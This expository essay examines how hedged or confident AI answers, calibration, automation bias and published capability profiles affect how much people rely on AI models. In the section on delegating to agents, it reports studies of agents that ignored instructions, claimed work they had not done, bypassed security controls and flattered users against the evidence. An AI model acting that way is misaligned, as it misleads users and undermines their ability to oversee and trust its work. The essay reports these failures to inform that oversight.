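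In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how hedging in AI answers affects people's decisions. They asked 404 US adults eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. Most participants also saw an invented AI search engine's answers, half of which were wrong. For two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

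| | AI, no hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Wish to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by 9 points. General hedges had smaller effects on both, and these could be due to chance. Neither kind changed how competent or honest participants thought the system was, but first-person hedges made them less willing to use it.

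The hedges appeared at random on right and wrong answers, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They helped because the AI was right only half the time, while people who searched without it were right 74% of the time. Anything that made participants rely on the AI less was therefore likely to help. The same random hedges on an AI that was right 95% of the time would probably have made people less accurate.

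Participants who saw first-person hedges were correct about equally often whether or not an answer was hedged (76% and 74%). The hedges may have made them more careful with all the answers. This general caution is useful when a system is unreliable throughout, but it doesn't help people learn where an uneven model fails.

### How accurate models' stated confidence is

A hedge is informative only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Take a model that is right 80% of the time. If it hedges on 30% of all its answers at random, a hedged answer still has an 80% chance of being right. If it hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, the chance is

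0.08 / (0.08 + 0.12) = 40%

for a hedged answer and 90% for an unhedged one.

Recent models vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents from six AI companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. The stated confidence of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to its accuracy in the basic version of the test and slightly too high when the evidence was harder to find. Across all six companies' models, 120 of the 167 wrong answers had a stated confidence above 80%, and only 15 had a stated confidence below 50%.

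Some models are less confident than their accuracy warrants. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked models 200 multiple-choice questions of four types and scored their stated probabilities with a squared penalty. Claude Opus 4.6 scored best, though its stated confidence was lower than its accuracy on all four types. Two models scored better than the study's one human tester.

A more accurate model isn't always better calibrated. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model but had a calibration error of 0.27. Claude Opus 4.5 was right only 41% of the time but had a lower calibration error, 0.13. Most models were worst calibrated when they stated high confidence, which is when a user is least likely to check. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with an error below 0.01 at its highest confidence level.

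At the edge of what models can do, their confidence is still somewhat informative. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. It then attempted 87 of them. Its estimates predicted its successes with an AUC of 0.71, which might have been higher if the set had included conjectures it rated as hopeless.

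### Confidence in strong and weak areas

A model's stated confidence can match its overall accuracy but be wrong for particular kinds of tasks, as with the user's guess of 80% for both equations and clocks in the earlier example. If the model states the same confidence for every kind of task, users can't tell from it which answers to check.

GPT-5.6 Sol came close to this in the harder version of the agent test. It stated at least 90% confidence in 118 answers, and about 22 of them were wrong. It stated 60% to 89% confidence in five others, and four of those were wrong. Its less confident answers were usually wrong, but it gave most of its wrong answers with high confidence.

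Verbal hedges are also unreliable across tasks. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) studied 13 models on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by having it answer the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the new answers did not contradict the sentence. They averaged these figures for each hedge, such as "I think". For GPT-5, a hedge's average on one dataset predicted the confidence behind it to within 0.11 on new questions from that dataset, but only to within 0.26 on other datasets. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were 0.08 and 0.12.

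The confidence behind a given phrase also tended to be higher on datasets where GPT-5 was more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.63. A user who learned how much to trust "I think" in one of GPT-5's strong areas would therefore tend to trust it too much in a weak one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the correlation was only 0.07, so not all models have this problem. The study measured how consistent the answers were, not whether they were right, and a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

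### Whether users punish doubt

Even accurate hedges may not help if users ignore them or switch to a chatbot that sounds more certain. Yona and colleagues consider the objection that people prefer decisive answers and may see constant hedging as incompetence. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, so this preference could make models more decisive. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the same training may favour long, convincing explanations.

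People can prefer a false answer to none. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 US adults 18 questions with AI answers, some true and some deliberately fabricated. In four of the five groups, the AI refused to answer two or four of the questions. On five-point scales, participants rated fabricated answers about 0.8 points less accurate than true ones and 0.75 points less satisfying, but they were still more satisfied with fabricated answers than with refusals. Refusing some questions did not make the AI's other answers seem more accurate.

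When there were only two refusals, giving a reason for them, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Participants had not chosen the questions and lost nothing by believing a false answer, so they had little reason to value caution. A refusal also gives the user no answer, whereas a hedged answer may still be useful.

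Yona and colleagues favour hedging over refusal, partly because refusal discards many correct answers. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by refusing doubtful questions meant losing 52% of the correct answers. With an AUC of 0.85, the loss was about 28%. A model that hedges can give those answers and mark them as uncertain. To avoid annoying users, Yona and colleagues suggest attaching the doubt to a particular date or line of code instead of the whole reply.

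Confident errors can also reduce trust in a model. In the betting game described earlier, participants who saw five confident mistakes were still betting less at the end. Reactions outside the laboratory are more mixed. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about fabricated answers from chatbots. About half said such answers had not changed their trust, 20% reported a slight loss and 31% a large one. An example in the survey itself caused some of these losses. About one in nine said they adjusted their trust to the stakes. One of these respondents would trust ChatGPT on everyday purchases but never on important questions outside their own knowledge.

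The evidence that users ignore frequent hedges is weaker. Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues still gave the same answer as the AI on 73% of the questions where it hedged in the first person. But they saw only four hedges in one sitting, which is too few to show whether people stop noticing them after months of use. Microsoft's design guidance lists first-person hedges as one way to reduce over-reliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users.

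Participants were less willing to use the hedging system, which is the best evidence that users punish doubt. But the hedges were placed at random, so they didn't show participants which answers were wrong. Users might be more willing to use a model that hedged mainly on its errors than one that hedged at random, because the hedges would help them spot wrong answers.

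## Over-reliance and under-reliance on AI

A user who has formed a belief about an AI still has to decide what to do with its answer. The decision depends on how well they could do the task alone, how long it takes to check the answer, and how much harm a mistake would do.

Take an office worker who needs two texts translated, a note to a colleague and a contract. The worker could translate either text perfectly in 30 minutes, or could check the AI's version in 5 minutes and catch 80% of its mistakes. Let p be the chance that the AI's translation is right and L the harm from an undetected mistake, measured in minutes of trouble. If correcting a mistake takes no extra time, the expected costs are

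accept unchecked: (1 − p) × L

check first: 5 + (1 − p) × 0.2 × L

translate alone: 30

Suppose p is 90%, and a mistake loses the worker 10 minutes in the note and 600 in the contract. For the note, the worker loses an average of 1 minute by accepting and 5.2 by checking. For the contract, the worker loses an average of 60 minutes by accepting and 17 by checking. The worker should therefore send the note unchecked and check the contract.

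A worker who thinks the AI is right 99% of the time will expect to lose an average of 6 minutes by accepting its translation of the contract and 6.2 by checking it. This worker skips the check and actually loses 60 minutes on average. A worker who thinks the AI is right half the time will expect checking to take 65 minutes, and will spend 30 minutes translating the contract alone. Any belief from 80% to 98% leads the worker to check, which is the right choice, so a false belief does harm only if it is wrong enough to change what the user does.

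### Trust in a system and trust in its parts

*Trust in automation* (2004), by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See, is the standard account of how trust should match ability. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, trust grows out of beliefs and leads to an intention to rely on the system, but other factors also affect what people do. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. People's confidence in their own ability also affects reliance. In one study they review, a car navigation system's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in an unfamiliar one.

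Lee and See describe several ways in which trust can fail to match ability. In the earlier example, a user expects a model to get 80% of both algebra questions and clock readings right, when it gets 95% and 65%. This trust has low functional specificity because it is based on the system as a whole and not on its separate functions. A user who expects 82% on algebra and 78% on clocks has trust with poor resolution, since a 30-point difference in ability produces only a 4-point difference in trust. Temporal specificity is how well trust adjusts when ability changes, for example after an update.

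People can trust some parts of a system much more than others. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Trust was less specific in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, where an assistant's record on one task affected how much people trusted it on the next. Lee and See note that how specific trust is depends on the information operators get and on their goals. It may be harder to trust a chatbot task by task because its functions, unlike industrial controllers, are not visibly separate.

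People can also rely on a system despite a fault they understand. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and that people relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. If users know that a model is bad at reading clocks, that weakness therefore need not stop them from trusting its algebra.

Small differences in initial trust can grow because people who use a system can come to trust it more, while those who avoid it, like the cautious users in Gans's model, learn nothing new about it. Lee and See suggest that this feedback may explain why people's trust in the same automation varies so much.

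### Measuring the two errors separately

Average trust cannot show whether someone relies on an AI too much or too little. Suppose the model above answers 100 algebra questions and 100 clock-reading questions, and gets 160 right and 40 wrong. Three users each accept 160 of the answers. Ana accepts 80 of each kind at random. Ben accepts all the algebra answers and 60 of the clock readings, and he can spot most of the wrong readings. Carla accepts all the clock readings and a random 60 of the algebra answers.

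| | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 128 | 32 | 32 | 8 | 80% | 20% |
| Ben | 150 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 25% | 6% |
| Carla | 122 | 38 | 38 | 2 | 95% | 24% |

Over-reliance here is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right answers that the user rejects. All three users could truthfully say they trust the model 80% of the time, which equals its accuracy. Whenever a user accepts as many answers as the model gets right, the number of wrong answers they accept equals the number of right answers they reject. In this example, that number could be anything from 0 to 40.

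The rates can also mislead. If a better model gets 190 of the 200 answers right and a user accepts everything, the over-reliance rate is 100%, but the user accepts only 10 wrong answers, compared with Ana's 32. A study of reliance therefore needs to report the number of errors as well as the rates. It also needs to estimate how many tasks users never gave the AI, because under-reliance includes not asking for help the AI could have given. Accepting a wrong answer is not always a bad decision. The office worker who sends the note unchecked will sometimes send a mistake, but checking every note would be more trouble than the occasional mistake.

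### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not report it. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites the American case Mata v. Avianca, in which the court sanctioned a lawyer who had submitted citations made up by an AI.

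*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, explains such errors mainly by attention. People become complacent about an automated task when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. The experiments that Lee and See describe fit this explanation. People who had other work to do while monitoring a highly reliable system often missed its failures, but people who only monitored it caught almost all of them.

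Researchers repeated the multitask experiment with experienced pilots and with rarer failures, in case inexperienced participants or an unrealistically high failure rate explained the original findings. The results were the same. Expertise helps people recognise an error only if they look for it, and even experts who look can go wrong. Qi and Wang cite a 2023 study in which incorrect AI results led radiologists away from diagnoses they would otherwise have got right.

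A reliable system also gives people little reason to keep checking its answers. Someone who checks 50 answers from a model that is right 99% of the time has a 61% chance of finding no mistakes. If those answers all come from one of the model's strong areas, the user may stop checking just before moving on to a weak one.

People can miss errors without being careless, though. Lee and See mention the view that operators who check only occasionally may be sensibly balancing the effort of monitoring against the chance of a failure. To show bias, researchers have to establish that people checked less than this trade-off justified.

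### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People can also reject automated advice that is better than their own judgement. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants forecast how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Before the paid forecasts, the researchers showed each participant how a statistical model's forecasts compared with the true results, how a human forecaster had done, both, or neither. Participants then had to choose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or the human's.

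People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than the human in all five studies. Human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's for the students and 90% to 97% more for the airline rankings. The 741 people who saw both the model's and the human's results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 610 of them saw it do better. In the first study, people rated their confidence in the model at about 2.6 out of 5 if they had seen its results and about 3.1 if they had not. Seeing a human's larger errors usually did not reduce confidence in the human.

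Later experiments seemed to find the opposite. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then let them revise their guess after advising them all that it was 163 pounds. Half were told that this advice came from an algorithm, and half that it was the average guess of other people. The first group moved their guesses 45% of the way towards the advice, and the second group 30%. Other academics who were told about a similar experiment predicted that people would prefer human advice.

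The two sets of results are compatible, because Logg and colleagues studied people who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen the model make mistakes either preferred it or had no clear preference, and aversion appeared after people saw it err.

People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, 88% of participants chose an algorithm's forecast over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were less willing to use the model when their bonus depended on getting within 20 percentiles of the right answer than when the target was stricter. With the easier target, they were more confident in themselves but no less confident in the model. If people generally prefer their own judgement on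 tasks that feel easy, that preference would protect them from an AI that fails at easy tasks, but it would also lead them to redo much correct work.

Evidence is mixed on whether people rely less on algorithms for subjective tasks. Qi and Wang cite a 2019 study by Castelo and colleagues in which consumers discounted algorithms' advice on tasks that seemed subjective. Yet Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people, even when predicting whom a stranger would find attractive. One possible explanation is that a prediction about a stranger's opinion can be right or wrong, while people choosing a film for themselves may feel that no one else can judge what they will like.

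Higher stakes can increase aversion to algorithms. In an experiment by Filiz and colleagues, 71% of participants chose an algorithm for less serious decisions and 51% for more serious ones. If the algorithm is more accurate, people should want it most for serious decisions.

Appreciation is also different from over-reliance. The man in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so the advice was almost perfect, and people who moved 45% of the way towards it still relied on it too little. Logg and colleagues note that people should usually give advice from one random adviser a weight of about 50%, but typically give it 30% to 35%. Participants in Rebholz's experiment, by contrast, gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of more than 50%.

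Experts in these studies relied too little on advice, whereas the pilots who missed failures relied too much on automation. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, which made their forecasts less accurate. They may have differed from the pilots because they had to make their own forecast before seeing the advice, which gave them an answer to defend, while the pilots were monitoring a system that was already doing the job. The two groups of forecasters also differed in characteristics such as age and sex, so expertise may not fully explain the difference between them.

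### The consultant experiment and later field studies

The experiment that introduced the term "jagged frontier" shows people over-relying on an uneven model. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Some consultants did 18 tasks within GPT-4's ability, all about developing and marketing a new shoe. On average, those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders scored their work more than 40% higher.

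Other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The researchers designed this task to be beyond GPT-4's ability, with important details in the interviews that changed what the spreadsheet seemed to show. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction.

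On average, AI reduced the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points, from about 84% to 65%. In relative terms, that is 23% fewer correct answers and more than twice as many wrong ones (35% instead of 16%). The 12.2% gain in tasks completed is also relative, so someone who would have completed 10 tasks without AI completed about 11 with it.

These figures are out of date because better models have long since replaced GPT-4. The researchers also chose the brand task because GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the result does not measure how often consultants face such tasks. It still shows that skilled professionals can do worse with an AI than without it when they cannot tell that a task is beyond its abilities.

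Field studies from 2025 and 2026 have also found both gains and losses. Qi and Wang cite research in which AI raised productivity in customer service and software development. They also cite a 2026 study in which AI made customer-service chats more efficient but substantially lowered customers' ratings, which a company measuring only speed would have missed.

In a randomised experiment by METR in 2025, experienced open-source programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. Their work took 19% longer with the tools, yet even after the experiment they believed that AI had saved them time. Programming tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. The mistaken belief may have persisted, though, because people rarely do the same job both with and without AI.

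Some evidence also suggests that people under-use AI. Qi and Wang cite a 2026 report by the software company WalkMe in which 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools and done tasks by hand in the previous month, and another 33% had not used AI at all. These figures don't measure how much of the non-use was under-reliance, since some workers may have been right that the tool would do the job badly or take longer.

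### Whether better models can worsen joint results

A company might expect a better model to produce better work whatever its staff believe about it. Qi and Wang challenge this with a mathematical model of a worker who sets up each project, lets an AI attempt it and then spends time t reviewing the result. If the AI fails with probability f, the chance that the project succeeds is

1 − f × e^(−t)

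so more review makes success more likely, but each extra hour adds less than the one before. The worker has a fixed number of hours and wants as many successful projects as possible. Time spent on one project is time lost for others, so a worker who thinks highly of the AI will review less and start more projects.

The following table applies their formulas to an invented case with 100 hours of work and one hour to set up each project. The overconfident worker thinks the AI's chance of failure is f³, and the sceptical worker thinks it is the cube root of f. For example, if the AI succeeds 20% of the time, the overconfident worker believes it succeeds 49% of the time. The last three columns give the expected number of successful projects.

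| AI's success rate without review | Accurate worker | Overconfident worker | Sceptical worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 10% | 33 | 32 | 33 |
| 20% | 36 | 23 | 35 |
| 30% | 38 | 30 | 37 |
| 40% | 43 | 40 | 40 |

When the AI's success rate rises from 10% to 20%, the overconfident worker almost stops reviewing. The number of projects rises from 60 to 96, but most now fail, and the worker completes fewer successfully than with no AI. The sceptical worker reviews too much but never does worse when the AI improves.

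Qi and Wang prove that, in their model, strong enough overconfidence in the AI makes results worse over some range of improvement, while underestimating the AI only makes the gains smaller. They also show that the employer's profit falls even more sharply than output, because the employer pays for the AI on every extra project.

Qi and Wang did not test this theory on workers. The studies they cite show that people misjudge AI, but not that a better model made those people's results worse. The closest evidence is the game that Bansal and colleagues ran, in which an update could make the AI more accurate and still hurt players by introducing new kinds of error. Those players were hurt because their knowledge of where the AI failed was out of date, whereas the worker in Qi and Wang's theory overestimates the AI across the board.

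Small overestimates need not cause a reversal, and the reversal disappears once the AI is good enough. In the invented case, even a worker with accurate beliefs should stop reviewing when the AI succeeds half the time, because a failed project wastes only the time spent on it. That could be reasonable for advertising slogans but would be absurd for drug doses. The theory also assumes that workers keep overestimating the AI as it improves. Qi and Wang argue that these errors persist because models change quickly and results vary between tasks. People do update their beliefs slowly, but workers who saw most of their projects fail would presumably start reviewing again.

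### Delegating work to agents

Reliance is harder to judge when an AI agent carries out a long task, because the user hands over many decisions at once and may see only the result. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums about AI for cases where an agent handled a job in a way the user did not expect, leaving out cases where it lacked the ability. A language model found such failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted them into 23 types.

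The most common type of reported failure, at 15%, was an agent that kept running without making progress. Agents ignored an explicit instruction in 13% of the reported failures, departed from the expected course of work in 12%, and reported work they had not done in 10%. These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail. Also, most of the larger forums were about programming.

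In July and August 2026, the researchers described some of these failures to 73 experienced users of agents. Each user rated five types for how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice. Users tended to rate the more serious types as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. They rated an agent bypassing a security control as the most serious failure, but only 5 of the 17 people who rated it had experienced it. By comparison, 15 of 17 had experienced an agent giving in to the user against the evidence.

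If these ratings are right, users mostly learn about agents from their less serious failures. But the ratings are the opinions of at most 17 people for each type, and Mittal and colleagues did not test whether users noticed real failures. Some people may have rated a failure as serious because it would be hard to notice. The reported number of people who had experienced a hidden failure is probably too low, since people can't report failures they missed.

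Users also forget many of the failures they do notice. When the researchers asked for an example at the start, only 36 of the 73 users described a specific failure of this kind. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, though 13 of the 16 people who later rated it had experienced it. A survey that asks people to recall an agent's mistakes will therefore not reliably show which ones they have encountered.

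Users who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than those who had only read about it, and they were more willing to keep delegating. This looks like the reverse of algorithm aversion, but the study recruited frequent agent users, so people who had quit after a failure were unlikely to take part. Users can also respond to an agent's mistake by changing its instructions, whereas participants in the forecasting experiments could only choose whether to use the model.

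Checking an agent's work can use up the time that delegation was meant to save. One Reddit user found that one of 15 files was unchanged even though the agent had reported updating it, so reading the agent's summary was not enough. A participant in the study now reviews every code change before accepting it. Another Reddit user, who watches most of an agent's actions, wrote that this takes several times longer than doing the job alone.

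## Publishing a model's strengths and weaknesses

Developers know more about where a new model fails than its first users do, because they test it on thousands of questions before release. They can publish what they find as one overall score, a table of benchmark results, a profile of abilities, a profile of practical tasks or a list of known failures. A lay reader can learn something from each, but often not what they need to decide whether to use the model for a particular task.

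### Overall scores and benchmark tables

An overall score lets a reader rank models. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. Its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that model a score of 65, the highest of 74 models, where the median is 40. A reader can expect Fable 5.2 to beat most other models at tasks like those in the index, but the score doesn't mean it will get 65% of their own questions right. The same page ranks it 72nd of 73 for speed, with a wait of almost four minutes before an answer begins, and last for cost, at $26.54 per index task. Someone with a simple question may do better with a model that scores much lower on the index.

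A benchmark table contains more information, but mainly for people who know the tests. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra reports 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. Few people reading those figures would expect the model to misjudge the space on a bookshelf, as it did in Elorian's test.

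Developers also choose which results to put first. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with two solved problems in black hole physics and a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. These are real achievements, but most customers can learn little from them about how well the models would do their own work. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) reported complaints about the model in real use the day after Google unveiled it with impressive scores. The scores and the complaints could both be accurate, since users' tasks differ from the benchmarks.

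### Profiles of mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides this standard into ten abilities, taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth up to 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
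| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The totals show rapid progress, but the separate scores show that none of it came from storing long-term memories. A user who knows this has no reason to expect the model to remember today's correction next week unless the app saves it and supplies it again.

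Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every ability equal weight. A system that scored 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage would still get 9 points for speed, and Reynolds doubts that a system that can't retain anything between sessions should be called generally intelligent. Equal weighting is a problem for the total score, but much less of a problem for readers who can see all ten scores.

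The scores also stop at the level of a well-educated adult, so the profile shows where a model falls short of that level but not how far it exceeds it. GPT-5's score of 10 in mathematics covers school and college subjects from arithmetic to calculus, and a model that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same 10.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) avoids this limit by comparing a system with the full range of scores in a sample of people. A system might fall below the median person on attention, for example, or reach the 99th percentile on all ten abilities tested. Most readers can understand "worse than most people at attention", but they still have to work out whether proofreading a contract or planning a holiday depends on attention. Morris and colleagues likewise say that users may not know how to interpret a model's strengths and weaknesses until researchers show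 that scores on mental abilities predict how well it does real jobs.

### The jaggedness index

In January 2026 Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to measure how far a model's profile departs from the human pattern. For each task, they subtract the average human score, μ, from the model's score, x, and divide by the standard deviation of human scores, σ, which measures how widely people's scores vary:

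z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of 1 puts the model one standard deviation above the average person. Morris and colleagues then cap z, for example at 3 and −3, so that one enormous advantage does not swamp everything else. The list of z values is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of those values:

J = √[(1/N) × Σ(z − z̄)²]

where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average z. Their worked example uses the Gemini scores given earlier for a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles.

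| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its z | Gemini 3 Pro | Its z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro in mathematics, z is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. If human scores follow a bell curve, the model is in the top 3% of contestants in mathematics and the bottom 16% of people in visual reasoning. With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the z values, and it fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. The average z rose from 0.49 to 1.38, so the newer model performs better on these tasks as well as more evenly.

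Morris and colleagues acknowledge that two tasks can only illustrate the method. If a third task, such as reading clocks, gave both models a z of −3, the index would be 2.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, making the newer model more jagged.

The result also depends on which people provide the baseline. The example compares the models with expert contestants in mathematics but with people in general on the puzzles. If ordinary adults averaged 1 out of 15 in the contest, with a standard deviation of 1.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro's z would be 8.1, capped at 3, and the index would rise from 1.50 to 2.01 without any change in the model.

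A low index means that a model's performance relative to people is even across tasks, not that it is good. A model that scored two standard deviations below people on every task would have an index of zero. A model that answered every question in the example correctly would have z values of 2.50 and 1.57, and so an index of 0.47, only because people find the contest harder than the puzzles. Readers can use the index to see when a model's strengths are a poor guide to its other abilities, but they need the profile to see which tasks to avoid.

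### Benchmarked and perceived profiles

Morris and colleagues also want developers to compare the profile they measure with the one users perceive, since poor prompting or unrealistic benchmarks can make the two differ. It helps to distinguish the results users get from what they believe about the model, because problems with each need different remedies.

Suppose a model gets 95% of algebra questions and 65% of clock readings right on benchmarks. In practice, its users get correct answers 85% of the time on algebra and 60% on clocks, and they believe the figure is 80% for both. To close the 10-point gap between the benchmark and users' results on algebra, the developer could help people write better prompts or make the benchmark more realistic. Users also overestimate the model's accuracy on clocks by 20 points, and the developer would need to give them better information to correct that.

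Developers would also have to decide whether to measure the model alone or the whole product. GPT-4o, for example, miscounted the letters in "strawberry" unless it ran a short program. A profile of the model alone would understate what it can do for users whose app runs such programs automatically.

### Scales that predict success

Comparing a model with people does not directly show whether it will succeed at a new task. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built profiles of models to predict this. They wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands, each running from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven cover mental abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble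 that Anne moved while Sally was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities.

The researchers used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on the scales, and they tested 15 models on those questions. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right. To measure success at level 3 on one scale, for example, they used only questions that demanded no more than 3 on every other scale, so that higher demands elsewhere would not cause the failures.

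Their simplest example has four scales. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question requires 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. An average score would not show this mismatch. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics benchmark, but someone who knew only that score would have to give it the same chance of solving the easiest problem as the hardest.

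The scale for the amount of work is useful because a long task can be hard even if every step is easy. If a model gets a simple addition right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get ten in a row right only 74% of the time. A test that gives credit only if all ten are right would make the model look worse at arithmetic than it is.

To test the method, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict each model's successes from the ratings of the questions. Its average AUC was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of training and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out of training. Predicting from a model's average score alone gives 0.5, the same as guessing. The program's predicted probabilities were close to the actual success rates, with average calibration errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 in the same three tests.

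These predictions are good, but a program made them from 19 numbers per question: the 18 demands and a rating of how easy the answer was to guess. A person looking at a chart of 18 abilities would have to rate their own request on every scale. They might also think an ability of 4 means the model can do tasks at level 4, when it fails half of them. The scales are therefore more promising as the basis for software that estimates a model's chances of success than as a chart for the public.

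The models are also old. The best of them, OpenAI's o1, got 84% of the questions right, and the collection had too few very hard questions to find o1's limits. The method does not depend on those models, because developers can add harder questions and extend the scales upwards.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), which covers a study published in Nature, reports that researchers who disagree about whether models can reason have often used tests that demand very different levels of reasoning. Both sides can be partly right, and readers can't tell from a score labelled "reasoning" which level the test demanded.

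### Practical tasks and known failures

A profile organized by practical task is easier to interpret. If a developer reported that a model translates 90% of ordinary contracts without a serious mistake, a business owner would know roughly what to expect and could decide whether to check its translations.

A profile of a model's strengths and weaknesses is hard to write because there are so many tasks to cover. Morris and colleagues mention an American list of 232 work activities and a European list of about 14,000 skills. Few people would read a profile that long, and a short one has to leave out most of what people do. Even a table of the ten most common tasks in Appel and colleagues' sample of Claude conversations would leave out about three quarters of use.

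Developers could choose the tasks based on what people use a model for, another option that Morris and colleagues discuss. Such a profile would always be somewhat out of date, because people's uses change as models improve. A broad heading such as "translation" can also hide the unevenness the profile is meant to show, because it covers both a menu in Spanish and a poem in a language with few speakers.

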